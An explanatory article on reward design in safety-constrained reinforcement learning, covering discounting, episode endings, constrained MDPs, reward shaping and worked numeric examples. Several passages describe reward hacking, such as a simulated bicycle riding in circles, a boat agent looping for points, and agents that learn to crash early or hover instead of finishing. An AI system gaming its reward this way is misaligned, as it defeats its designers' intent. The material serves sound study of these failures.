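# Combining terminal rewards with per-step rewards in safety-constrained reinforcement learning

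## Rewards, episodes and safety constraints

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Someone who wants a robot to dock with a charging station writes a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens at each moment, instead of specifying the robot's movements. A learning algorithm then searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Researchers and engineers use the method for robot arms, self-driving cars, industrial processes and the later stages of training language models.

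Designers often combine two kinds of reward. A terminal reward is given only when an attempt reaches its natural end, for instance +10 for docking or −50 for a crash. A per-step reward is given at every step, such as a small bonus for moving closer or a small penalty for burning fuel. The two are easy to add, but the result is harder to predict because the learning algorithm maximises the total, regardless of which part the designer meant as the goal and which as a hint. Where the machine can hurt somebody or wreck itself, the designer must also decide whether to include harm in that total.

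### Policies and returns

Reinforcement learning is usually modelled as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent (the thing that learns and acts) is in a state, a description of the situation complete enough that knowing the past would not improve a prediction of what comes next. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, define it as a map from each state to a probability distribution over actions, so the choice can be random. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to an end.

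The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with a discount for delay:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here rₙ is the reward on step n, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, so the reward on step n has weight γⁿ⁻¹. Because the return usually depends partly on chance, algorithms maximise the expected return, which is the average over many episodes.

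Discounting keeps the sum finite when an episode could run forever, and it makes an early reward worth more than a late one. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives an example with γ = 0.99 and a terminal reward of 1, which is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps and 0.84 to one that needs 17. The overview uses 0.99¹⁵ for the 15-step case, whereas the formula above gives 0.99¹⁴. The two conventions differ by one factor of γ, which scales every policy's return equally and so doesn't change which policy is best. The overview also interprets 1 − γ as the assumed probability that everything stops at the next step, which is 1% when γ = 0.99.

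That reading helps in a simple example. A robot can reach its goal in 10 steps by a direct route or 14 steps by a detour. The direct route has a 1% chance of a crash on step 5, which would end the episode. Reaching the goal gives a reward of +10, all other rewards are zero, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

| Route | Steps | Chance of arriving | Weight on the goal reward | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
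| Direct | 10 | 0.99 | 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.914 | 9.04 |
| Detour | 14 | 1 | 0.99¹³ ≈ 0.878 | 8.78 |

The best policy under this reward function takes the direct route and crashes on about one trip in a hundred. A crash gives a reward of zero, so the agent loses only the +10 it would have received for arriving. A 1% chance of losing that reward multiplies the expected return by 0.99, as does arriving one step later. The detour takes four extra steps, so it reduces the expected return more than a 1% risk of destroying the robot does.

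The discount factor alone produces this preference. With γ = 1, the direct route would be worth 9.90 and the detour 10, and the detour is better for any γ above about 0.9975. A designer who picked 0.99 because it is a common default has also, perhaps without noticing, set how much crash risk the robot will accept to save time. The obvious fix is a failure penalty, a negative terminal reward for crashing. For this robot, simple algebra gives the break-even penalty, beyond which the detour becomes the better choice.

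### How an episode ends

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a widely used open-source interface between learning algorithms and simulated environments, distinguishes two ways an episode can end. Termination depends on the state the agent has reached, typically a success such as docking or a failure such as crashing. Truncation ends the episode when the task could have continued, because of a time limit that usually isn't part of the task.

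The label matters because most algorithms learn from estimates of value, meaning the expected return from a given state onwards. After a termination the agent can earn nothing more, so the algorithm sets the value of what follows to zero. After a truncation the algorithm should instead use its own estimate of what the agent would have earned, which is called bootstrapping. Suppose a time limit ends the episode when the robot is three safe steps from its goal. The true value of that position is 0.99² × 10, or about 9.80. If the software records the cut-off as a termination, it sets this value to zero, and the agent wrongly learns that a position close to the goal is worthless.

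*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) demonstrated the effect in a small grid task with an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated values. The agent that bootstrapped at the time limit learned the policy that is best when time is unlimited, which was to always head for the most rewarding goal. The standard agent, which treated the limit as a real ending, did not learn this policy.

The choice between termination and truncation also affects safety. Towers and colleagues describe a car that must complete a fixed number of laps as fast as possible. If the last lap ends in termination, the agent loses no reward for crossing the line on course to crash, because the episode ends before the crash. If it ends in truncation, the agent has reason to drive as though the race continued, which gives up some reward within the measured laps but makes driving near the end safer. The designer has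 to know whether a crash after the line matters in the real task before choosing between the two. OpenAI Gym, the interface that Gymnasium replaced, did not clearly separate the two signals, so what "done" meant in an older experiment is worth checking.

### Counting harm separately

A failure penalty puts a price on a crash in the same currency as everything else. The alternative is to keep a second set of books. A cost is a signal that counts safety violations and stays apart from the reward: in the example, 1 on a step where the robot crashes and 0 on every other step. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, asks for the policy that does best on reward among those that keep the cost within a limit d:

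maximise E[Σ γⁿ⁻¹rₙ] subject to E[Σ cₙ] ≤ d

E is the average over episodes, and cₙ is the cost on step n. Some versions discount the costs as well. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) uses discounted costs but notes that many tasks set their limit on the undiscounted total for an episode. The two totals are on different scales, so a limit meant for one is wrong for the other.

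The constraint limits the average cost over trips. The direct route has an expected cost of 0.01 and the detour a cost of 0, so with a limit of 0.02 the robot still takes the direct route. A limit of 0.001 rules out taking it every time, but a policy may choose between the routes at random. The best permitted policy takes the direct route with probability 0.1 and the detour otherwise, for an expected return of about 8.80. It meets the constraint exactly but still crashes on average once in every thousand trips.

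Whether individual safety violations are acceptable depends on the machine. For a vacuum cleaner they probably are. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), written with chemical plants in mind, stresses that a CMDP offers only statistical guarantees. It limits the expected cost over many episodes but does not forbid an individual violation. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the same limitation by proposing to check each action, just before the agent carries it out, against a threshold derived from the remaining budget. This is a kind of safety filter, a monitor that replaces any action that would lead out of the safe set.

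*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common constraints, including stricter ones. Some cap the probability of entering an unsafe state during an episode. Others require the cost to stay under its threshold at every step with probability one, which would forbid the robot's direct route regardless of the coin. The constraint on expected total cost remains among the most popular, and the survey gives a mathematical reason. Cost adds up in the same way as reward, so an algorithm can combine the two into a single sum with an adjustable weight, the Lagrange multiplier. The constraint therefore often becomes a penalty again during training, though the algorithm can now adjust the penalty's weight.

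### Reward hacking

The robot that risks a crash to save four steps is a mild case of reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) recounts a well-known case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm gave an agent riding a simulated bicycle extra reward for progress. The agent rode in circles to collect that reward repeatedly instead of going to the goal.

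Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare the true reward, which captures what the designer wants, with a proxy, the reward the agent trains on. The proxy is unhackable if raising the expected return under the proxy can never lower the expected return under the true reward. If an agent may use any policy, including randomized ones, two reward functions that rank policies differently can be unhackable only when one of them is constant and therefore useless as a guide. This theorem concerns which policies are possible and gives no estimate of how often training finds a bad one. Skalse and colleagues also show that useful unhackable pairs always exist when the agent is limited to a finite set of policies. Still, the theorem is a good reason to doubt that writing the reward a bit more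 carefully will eliminate the problem.

A definition in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) is more useful for following a training run. Under this definition, a change of policy induces reward hacking if it raises the return under the training reward but lowers the return under the intended reward. The robot's switch from the detour to the direct route can meet this definition. The switch raises its training return from 8.78 to 9.04 because the training reward has no term for crashes. If the designer minds a broken robot enough, the same switch lowers the return under the intended reward, which would include that term.

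### Two meanings of "safe"

Reward shaping adds extra rewards to speed up learning, and researchers who study it call a shaping method "safe" when the extra rewards are guaranteed not to harm learning. This use of the word can mislead newcomers because, as Knox and colleagues point out, it differs from the everyday sense of avoiding harm to people or property. The usual guarantee is policy invariance, meaning that the best policies are the same with the added reward as without it. Ng, Harada and Russell established the classic case in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, for potential-based shaping, which rewards the agent for changes in a number assigned to each state.

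The technical sense does not imply the everyday one. If potential-based shaping is added to the robot's reward, the robot may learn the direct route faster, but that route is still its best policy and still has a 1% chance of a crash.

Bahrpeyma divides the technical sense of safety into three kinds and asks researchers to report each separately: whether shaping preserves the intended optimum, whether learning stays stable while the reward changes, and whether the source of the shaping signal stays reliable in the situations the agent encounters. These are all worth knowing, but an agent could meet all three criteria and still run somebody over if the original reward made that the best thing to do.

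Avoiding harm doesn't require policy invariance either. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target past two pillars whose size and exact position it could not observe. With a penalty for collisions but none for near misses, the arm learned to pass the pillars with a minimum clearance of 9.6 millimetres. Hao then added a per-step penalty that begins 80 millimetres from a pillar's surface and grows as the arm comes closer. This penalty depends on the arm's position rather than on the change between two positions, so it is not potential-based shaping, despite the "potential field" in the title. Hao says that it changes the best policy and is meant to. The clearance rose to 47.9 millimetres. When Hao thickened the pillars from the 30-millimetre radius used in training to as much as 55 millimetres,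 the arm still reached its target without a collision in more than 88% of episodes, while arms trained without the extra term fell below 10% at the largest size. The extra term also made the path about 19% longer. This is one task in simulation, but it shows that a reward term can make a robot safer even though it changes the best policy.

A penalty that sounds prudent can also make behaviour less safe. Knox and colleagues found one published driving reward that penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. It is clearer to call the reward-shaping property "policy invariance" and reserve "safe" for behaviour that avoids harm.

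For the robot with two routes, a designer could raise the discount factor, penalize the crash, penalize every step spent near the danger, cap the crash rate, or install a filter that blocks the dangerous move. These options are not interchangeable, because each changes what the robot learns or what it is able to do. The designer must decide what to reward or penalize at the end of an episode, what to reward or penalize along the way, and what to handle outside the reward.

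## Rewards given only when an episode ends

A terminal reward depends only on how an episode ended. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents on a balancing task and two spacecraft-docking tasks. Their terminal rewards for docking cover the usual endings:

| Ending | Condition | Reward |
|---|---|---|
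| Docked | within 20 m of the target, at 0.2 m/s or slower | +1 |
| Crashed | within 20 m, faster than 0.2 m/s | −1 |
| Out of bounds | more than 200 m away | −1 |
| Out of time or control budget | over the limit | −1 |

The first two rows differ only in speed, so together they define docking as a slow arrival. The third removes any gain from flying away, and the fourth puts a price on stalling. (The agents also earned a small per-step reward for closing the distance.)

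The three failures carry the same penalty, but discounting makes later failures count for less. For one of their two learning algorithms, Hamilton and colleagues used a discount factor of about 0.989. From the start of an episode, a crash on step 100 then counts for −0.32, while running out of time on step 1,000 counts for about −0.00001. With a discounted terminal reward, it is better for the agent to succeed early and fail late. Designers usually want this, but a penalty far enough in the future has almost no effect.

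Terminal rewards are attractive because they measure the outcome and leave the method open. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) contrasts this with an earlier project that taught a robot to stack bricks using a cost function with five carefully weighted terms. A plain success signal needs no weights, and it works even when the designer doesn't know what good behaviour looks like. *Aquatic Navigation* (Corsi, Farinelli and Camponogara, 2024) adds that such rewards are harder to hack, which is plausible, though the paper doesn't test it. But a terminal reward ignores everything that doesn't change the outcome. A spacecraft that skims the target's hull and then docks slowly gets the same +1 as one that keeps its distance before docking.

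### When the agent never finds the goal

An untrained agent acts more or less at random, and a reward for reaching the goal can't guide it until it has reached the goal once. Suppose a robot picks one of four directions at each step, and only one sequence of 10 moves leads to its dock. Random choices produce that sequence with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. At 20 moves, the probability is about one in a trillion. Most real tasks allow many successful paths, which makes success more likely, but *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) describes the same general pattern, in which the chance of reaching the goal at random falls exponentially as the goal gets further away.

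Failure penalties are much easier to find than success rewards, because a random agent crashes constantly. The agent therefore learns what to avoid before it first succeeds, and often the surest way to avoid a crash is to stay still.

Andrychowicz and colleagues found a way to learn from the failed attempts, which they compare to a hockey shot that misses to the right but would have scored if the net had stood further right. Their method, hindsight relabelling, gives the policy a goal as an input along with the state. After each episode, the algorithm stores every step with the original goal, and again with a goal that the episode did reach, such as its final position. It recomputes the rewards for the substituted goal, so the second copy ends in success. This works because the goal affects which actions the agent takes but not what those actions do. The method requires a learning algorithm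 that can use actions chosen for some other purpose.

"Hindsight Experience Replay" first tested relabelling on a task in which the agent flips one bit at a time to make a row of n bits match a target row. In an episode of n steps, random flipping visits at most n + 1 of the 2ⁿ possible rows, so the chance of hitting the target is at most about 1 in 585 with 13 bits and 1 in 27 billion with 40. A standard algorithm solved the task with up to 13 bits, or up to 50 when relabelling was added.

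Relabelling also made it possible to train a simulated robot arm to push, slide and lift objects. In these experiments, the method worked better with a plain success signal than with a shaped reward. For the lifting task, however, Andrychowicz and colleagues started half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* argues that even with relabelling, exploration must still reach the real goals by luck. *GCHR* (2025), which builds on relabelling, calls sparse rewards a fundamental challenge for agents that must reach specified goals.

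For safety, the recomputed reward also has to keep any crash penalty. Otherwise the algorithm treats an episode that ended in a crash into a wall as a success at reaching the wall.

### A failure in a cave and a success in a car park

Corsi and colleagues trained a simulated underwater vehicle to find its way through caves without a map. It never reached the goal with terminal rewards alone (+10 for the goal, −10 for a collision, −1 for running out of time), but it did when they added a reward for progress at every step. However, the second version also raised the goal reward to 500 and cut the collision penalty to 0.01. The comparison therefore shows that this set of terminal rewards failed, but it can't separate the effect of frequent feedback from the effect of the new amounts.

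Seven years earlier, Plessen (2017) had taken the opposite position in *Automating Vehicles by Deep Reinforcement Learning using Task Separation with Hill Climbing*. Plessen wanted a car to reach a given position and heading, and showed how a per-step penalty for distance and heading error can make standing still the best policy. For example, a car may already be in the right place but face 90 degrees the wrong way. It can't turn on the spot, so it has to drive off and come back, and the extra distance penalties can add up to more than the heading penalties for staying put. An obstacle between the car and its goal can have the same effect.

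Plessen therefore gave −1 on every step until the goal and minus infinity for a crash. Andrychowicz and colleagues used the same −1. It looks like a per-step reward, but it is a terminal reward in disguise. If the agent reaches the goal on step N, and that step itself costs nothing, the return is

−(1 + γ + … + γᴺ⁻²) = γᴺ⁻¹/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ)

The last term is the same for every policy, so the agent ranks policies exactly as if it received a single terminal reward of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99.

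Differences between the learning algorithms help reconcile the two results. Corsi and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular method that adjusts the policy towards actions that have earned more reward. Plessen pointed out that such methods get no signal about how to improve while every attempt earns the same reward. Plessen's method made random changes to the weights of a small neural network and kept the best version. On one manoeuvre, it found a solution within 1,000 trial runs, while PPO did not. But the sparse reward wasn't enough when the car also had to arrive at a set speed, and Plessen had to restrict the speeds available near the goal.

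More recent designs often mix the two kinds of reward. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz, 2026) trains a drone with a net to catch another drone. The pursuer gains 10 for a catch and loses 30 for hitting the ground or leaving the arena. At every step, it also loses 0.001 for each metre between it and the target. A pursuer that stays 10 metres behind for a full episode of 1,000 steps therefore loses 10 before discounting, which equals the reward for a catch.

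### When crashing early pays

A reward of −1 per step is equivalent to a terminal reward only if reaching the goal is the sole way to end the episode. If a crash also ends it, crashing gives a higher return than never reaching the goal. Plessen's infinite penalty prevents this in a simulation without chance events, but if every policy carried some unavoidable risk of crashing, every policy would have an expected return of minus infinity.

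An example shows the trap with finite numbers. A spacecraft receives a penalty of 1 per step for fuel use and misalignment, a reward of 50 for docking, and a penalty of 20 for crashing. Docking takes 100 steps, the spacecraft can crash on step 10, and its fuel lasts 150 steps. Rewards are not discounted.

| Behaviour | Crash ends the episode | Crash doesn't end it | Crash ends it, 5 added per step |
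|---|---|---|---|
| Dock on step 100 | −50 | −50 | 450 |
| Crash on step 10 | −30 | −170 | 20 |
| Hover until step 150 | −150 | −150 | 600 |

In the first design, the best behaviour is to crash as soon as possible. The incentive to crash is even stronger early in training, when the agent hasn't discovered docking and is in effect choosing between −30 and −150. Letting the episode continue after a crash fixes the problem, and so would a failure penalty above 40. Adding 5 to every reward also makes crashing unattractive, but the best behaviour is then to hover until the fuel runs out.

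Oestreich, Linares and Gondhalekar (2020), in *Autonomous Six-Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Docking Maneuvers via Reinforcement Learning*, let the episode continue after a collision. They simulated the Apollo manoeuvre in which the command module turns around and docks with the lunar module, controlling both position and orientation. Nearly all of their per-step terms are penalties for departing from a reference acceleration, pointing or rotating wrongly, or using the thrusters. Docking earns a reward of 1,000. They warn that ending the episode at a collision may teach the agent to collide as quickly as possible to avoid the other penalties. Instead, the agent receives a penalty of up to 10 for each second its docking port is inside the target's boundary, and the penalty is larger further from the correct position. The trained policy docked in all 1,000 test runs without a collision. They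 offer the warning as practical advice and report no comparison run in which collisions ended the episode.

They also considered the docking bonus too rare to learn from alone. To keep discounting from reducing the bonus too much, they gave it a discount factor of 0.995, compared with 0.98 for the penalties. If docking takes 117 steps, the bonus is worth about 559 at the start of the episode, compared with 96 under the lower factor.

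In Hamilton and colleagues' balancing task, the agent must keep a pendulum within 1 radian of upright, and the episode ends if it fails. The original reward was a penalty for tilt, speed and effort, with a maximum of zero. Hamilton and colleagues added 5 to every reward so that most would be positive, because an agent facing mostly negative rewards might learn to end the episode quickly.

The published equations confirm that, without the offset, falling quickly can bring a smaller penalty than catching the pendulum. If the pendulum starts at rest 0.8 radians from upright, the furthest tilt at which an episode can begin, full torque in the wrong direction ends the episode in two steps, for a total penalty of about 2.75. Catching the pendulum from there brings a total penalty of more than 4, whatever the controller does. With the offset, the quick fall gives a total reward of about 7, while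 a well-balanced episode of 200 steps gives close to 1,000.

Oddly, the settings list a discount factor of 0 for one of the two algorithms on this task. An agent with that setting maximizes only its next reward, so a constant offset can't change its best policy. The offset could matter only for the other algorithm, which used 0.99. Adding an offset suits the pendulum task because the agent's only goal is to last longer. In the docking example, it would reward the agent for taking longer to dock.

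### Which unsafe events should end an episode

Unlike Oestreich and colleagues, Hamilton and colleagues would end the episode at a crash. They reason that a real vehicle can't carry on after a crash, so an agent that trains past one has to learn what to do in a situation that will never arise. They contrast this with breaking a speed limit, from which a vehicle can recover. They also end the episode when a pendulum passes 1 radian, even though it could recover by swinging back up, because they don't want the agent to spend its training learning to swing.

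In the drone experiments, whether a collision ends the episode depends on the type of collision. In the first experiment, Gavin and colleagues end the episode when a drone hits the ground or leaves the arena. If the two drones touch, the episode continues and each receives a penalty of 0.1 per step of contact. They chose this so that the drones could gradually learn to avoid each other without neglecting the chase. The pursuer must get very close to intercept its target, and an agent might learn to keep away if every touch ended the episode.

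*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin and Bronz, 2026) extended the task to a team of pursuers a few months later. It kept the soft penalty for contact between a pursuer and the target, but a collision between two pursuers ends the episode and incurs a penalty of 10. Gavin and Bronz had also tried soft penalties for these collisions, but the pursuers took longer to learn to spread out. The difference makes sense because a pursuer has to approach its target but gains little from flying close to a teammate.

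Neither choice is based on how bad the event would be in reality, where contact between two drones could bring both down. At 100 steps per second, a tenth of a second of contact subtracts 1 from a pursuer's reward and a catch adds 10, so a catch with a brief bump scores higher than no catch. Gavin and colleagues report how often drones crashed but give no separate rate for contact between them. Even with the hard penalty, the trained pursuer crashed alone in 14.2% of episodes against the trained target in the smaller arena.

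Both papers also give no reward when the opponent crashes, so that neither side learns to win by forcing the other into the ground. The team version subtracts 0.04 from the pursuers' reward at each step to encourage them to finish quickly. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, as in the earlier experiment, an unsuccessful chase accumulates a penalty of 40 before discounting. This is more than the penalty of 30 for crashing at once, so pursuers have an incentive to crash. With the earlier discount factor of 0.99, the step penalties total at most 4 and the incentive disappears, but raising the discount factor alone could bring it back.

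### Why a time limit is not a failure

Recording a training cut-off as a termination harms good agents most, because they reach the limit most often. A pendulum agent at perfect balance earns 5 per step, so with a discount factor of 0.99 and no limit, its position is worth 500. At the 200-step cut-off, the learning algorithm instead receives a value of 5 for the same position. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* reports this effect in several simulated walking tasks, where standard agents kept pace at first, then levelled off as they became good enough to reach the limit more often.

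A simulated one-legged robot trained with bootstrapping at the cut-off learned to hop for at least a million steps, even though its training episodes lasted only 200. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also found significant improvements, particularly for the two simulated robots that reached the cut-off most easily.

A time limit that belongs to the task, such as a battery running out, is a natural end to an episode and can carry a terminal reward, but the agent then needs to observe how much time is left. The docking agents of Hamilton and colleagues observed only position and velocity, and the cave vehicle of Corsi and colleagues had no clock either, yet both faced a penalty of −1 for running out of time. An agent without a clock can't predict when the penalty will come, so the penalty lowers the estimated value of whatever state the agent was in when time ran out.

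Letting the agent observe the remaining time can make it take more risks near the deadline. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* includes a task in which a car waits in a queue and may overtake. Waiting moves it forward one place with probability 0.5. Overtaking does so with probability 0.8 but causes a collision with probability 0.1. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit. If the car is one place from the exit with two steps left, and an overtaking attempt that neither succeeds nor crashes leaves it in place, waiting first gives a 0.90 chance of getting out and overtaking first gives 0.88. With one step left, overtaking gives 0.8 and waiting 0.5. The best policy is therefore to wait until the last step and then accept a 10% risk of a collision, because the car can't earn any reward after the deadline.

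## Rewards given at every step

Per-step rewards give an agent something to learn from before it first reaches its goal. People often confuse three of them because all three seem to encourage the agent to reach the goal. In the formulas below, dₙ is the distance to the goal after step n, and c, w and k are positive numbers that the designer chooses.

| Reward | Amount on step n | Behaviour it favours |
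|---|---|---|
| Step cost | −c | Ending the episode in few steps |
| Proximity reward | w/(1 + dₙ), or −w·dₙ | Spending time close to the goal |
| Progress reward | k(dₙ₋₁ − dₙ) | Ending up closer than at the start |

At each step, a robot parked one metre from its goal loses c under a step cost, gains w/2 under the first kind of proximity reward, and gets nothing under a progress reward. Real reward functions often combine these terms. Hao's reward for a robot arm, for example, subtracted the arm's distance from the target at each step, added any distance the arm had just closed, and subtracted a step cost of 0.05.

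### When waiting pays more than arriving

Take the robot from the earlier example, with a reward of 10 for reaching its goal and a discount factor of 0.99, and add a proximity reward of 1/(1 + d) per step. From one metre away, the robot can move onto the goal, collect 10 and end the episode. Or it can stay where it is and collect 0.5 on every step, which is worth

0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + … = 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50

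The best policy therefore never arrives. In general, if an agent next to its goal can earn r per step by waiting and R by finishing, waiting is better whenever

r/(1 − γ) > R

With these numbers, waiting is worth more than the goal reward whenever r is above 0.1, which is the case anywhere within nine metres of the goal.

A deadline barely helps, since 23 steps of waiting at one metre are worth more than the reward for finishing. An agent that could observe the time remaining would wait until the last step and then finish. If the time limit only truncates the episode and the algorithm bootstraps correctly, waiting keeps its full value of 50. Raising the discount factor makes the problem worse. A factor of 0.999 would lead this robot to take the safe detour, but it would also raise the value of waiting at one metre from 50 to 500.

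The designer can instead raise the goal reward. The proximity reward never exceeds 1 per step, so with a goal reward above 100, an agent next to the goal does better to finish than to hover. The designer can also use the negative form, −d, so that the rewards for hovering at one metre add up to −100 in the long run. This removes the reason to hover, but it brings back the two problems from the previous section: a crash that ends the episode also ends the penalties, and a necessary detour away from the goal incurs large penalties. The positive form suits tasks in which the agent should reach a place and stay there, because staying at the goal earns the most reward if the episode continues after arrival.

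### When going in circles pays

An agent earns nothing for standing still under a progress reward, so hovering isn't a problem. Loops aren't a problem either if the agent loses as much reward per metre of retreat as it gains per metre of approach. Without discounting, the intermediate distances then cancel, and the total progress reward for an episode of N steps is k(d₀ − d_N), where k is the reward per metre and d₀ and d_N are the initial and final distances to the goal. A trip that ends where it began therefore earns zero.

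Discounting leaves a small remainder. For an episode that ends at the goal or never ends, the progress rewards add up to

k·d₀ − k(1 − γ)(d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …)

This is a fixed amount minus a distance penalty whose weight is 1% of k when γ is 0.99. The penalty is small but can change which policy is best. *NormGym* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must follow social norms while they navigate, warns that its own progress reward can do the same. Potential-based shaping avoids the problem by multiplying the new distance by γ.

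*Deep reinforcement learning oriented for real world dynamic scenarios* (Martínez, Riazuelo and Montano, 2022) used a progress reward to train a wheeled robot to drive among moving obstacles. The robot gained 2.5 for each metre it moved closer to the goal and lost 2.5 for each metre it moved away. It also received 15 for stopping at the goal and −15 for a collision. Circling earned it nothing, but the progress reward could offset the collision penalty. Before discounting, a robot that moves six metres closer and then crashes has a total of about zero, the same as one that never moves. This was possible in the arena, which measured eight metres by eight.

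An agent can accumulate reward by moving in loops if the reward for approaching the goal is larger than the penalty for moving away. This is why the simulated bicycle mentioned earlier rode in circles. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) at first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Each lap took it 40 to 100 metres closer to a distant goal and then the same distance away again, so it received a reward for half of the lap and no penalty for the other half. Randløv and Alstrøm add that circles of a certain size are physically very stable on a bicycle, which must have made the circling easier to sustain.

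Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, reduced the problem to a 20-by-20 grid. The agent started in one corner, the goal was in the opposite corner, and every move right or down earned 1. Over 100 episodes in each of 50 independent runs, the agent's performance got worse as it discovered that it could keep earning rewards by looping. With their discount factor of 0.99, stepping right and left forever is worth about 50, while the 38 moves to the goal are worth about 32. The reward at the goal, which is also discounted, would have to exceed about 27 to make reaching it worth more than this simplest loop.

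The same kind of bonus did less damage when Harutyunyan and colleagues applied it to balancing a pole on a cart. The aim is to keep the pole balanced as long as possible, so looping through the same states can be good behaviour.

Published reward functions for robots still contain loops that earn reward. In *Holistic Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Training of Autonomous Navigation Systems*, Kästner, Meusel and colleagues (2023) gave a robot 0.8 for each metre it moved towards the goal and subtracted 0.6 for each metre it moved away, so backing away by a metre and returning earned 0.2. Reaching the goal earned 45, so the robot would have to repeat the loop 225 times to match it, and they report that their robots took more direct paths than the planners used for comparison. The loop is a minor flaw when the robot can reach the goal, but if an obstacle blocked the way, it would be one of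 the few remaining sources of reward.

Adding a penalty for each step removes the incentive to loop only if the total penalty around the loop exceeds the bonuses earned there. In slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Toryn Klassen gives an example with a penalty of 1 per step, a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction, a reward of 100 at the goal and no discounting. One step forward and one step back earns (3 − 1) − 1 = 1, so the agent can collect more than 100 by repeating this often enough.

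A distance penalty can better prevent an agent from earning reward by repeatedly backing away and returning. Hao's arm was rewarded for progress and not penalized for retreating, but at every step it also received a penalty equal to its current distance from the target. If the arm backs away by a centimetre for one step, the extra distance penalty cancels the reward for coming back. If it stays away longer, the penalty exceeds that reward.

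Loops can also arise without any measure of distance. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes an agent trained on a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It could score this way without finishing the race, and it kept circling even though the boat repeatedly caught fire.

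### What a step cost buys

A step cost contains no information about where the goal is. It makes time expensive, and a faster route is often a riskier one. With no discounting, the robot in the running example prefers the detour, but a cost of 0.1 per step reverses this:

| Route | Expected steps | Without step cost | With a step cost of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 9.95 | 9.90 | 8.91 |
| Detour | 14 | 10.00 | 8.60 |

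The direct route is the better choice once the step penalty exceeds about 0.025, or 0.25% of the goal reward. A designer who adds a small step penalty to keep the robot from taking too long may therefore also have to raise the failure penalty.

Hao describes this trade-off in the arm experiment, where the time penalty on each step discourages long detours around the pillars. The distance penalty has a similar effect and is often larger. If distances are in metres, an arm 15 centimetres from its target loses 0.15 for distance and 0.05 for time on each step. The total of 0.2 equals the penalty for a step inside a pillar.

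These weights may explain a failure that Hao reports from preliminary runs. When a collision ended the episode, the arm trained without a penalty for near misses ended up colliding in every episode. If those runs used the same weights, an arm more than 15 centimetres from its target lost less reward by crashing at once than by taking one more step and then crashing. Crashing at once would have been its best option until it learned to collect the bonus for reaching the target. Hao then let the arm pass through the pillars for a penalty, so that a collision no longer ended the episode.

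### Why frequent rewards can help

The main argument for per-step rewards is that they make it easier to tell which action deserves the credit. Randløv's Danish article *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?", 1998) gives an example. The agent turns the handlebars a little one way, then the other, then back, and the bicycle falls over. One of those actions may have caused the fall, and another may have delayed it, but a single penalty at the end doesn't distinguish them.

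Randløv's algorithm kept a fading record of recent actions and spread credit or blame over them. Randløv gives a typical half-life of about 35 steps for this record, so an action taken 350 steps before the reward would receive about a thousandth of the credit given to the last action. A per-step reward given immediately after a good action avoids this loss.

Still, the agent in Randløv's article learned to balance with only a penalty for falling. It needed about 500 attempts on average before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds. Like other failure penalties, this one was easy for the agent to encounter, and each fall came soon after the actions that caused it.

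Per-step rewards are common, but few proofs show that they speed up learning. Bahrpeyma separates the question of whether an added reward keeps the best policy the best from the question of whether it makes that policy easier to find. There are established theoretical answers to the first question, but results on the second cover only particular constructions. The clearest example is in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. If the designer sets the potential of each state to the best return obtainable from it, learning becomes easy because an agent can find the best action by looking only one step ahead. But a designer who knew those values would already have solved the task. For rewards based on rough guides such as distance, the evidence for faster learning comes from experiments.

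### Comparisons on the same task

A fair test of reward timing keeps the total reward the same and changes only when agents receive it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning on Item-Compatibility Graphs for One-Dimensional Bin Packing* (2026) ran such a test on bin packing, where the goal is to fit items into as few bins as possible. Each item starts in its own bin, and each action merges two bins. One agent earned 1 for every merge, and another received a single penalty at the end equal to the number of bins left. Every merge removes one bin, so without discounting the two totals differ only by the number of items, and both rewards rank all policies in the same order. The terminal reward never did better than the per-step reward.

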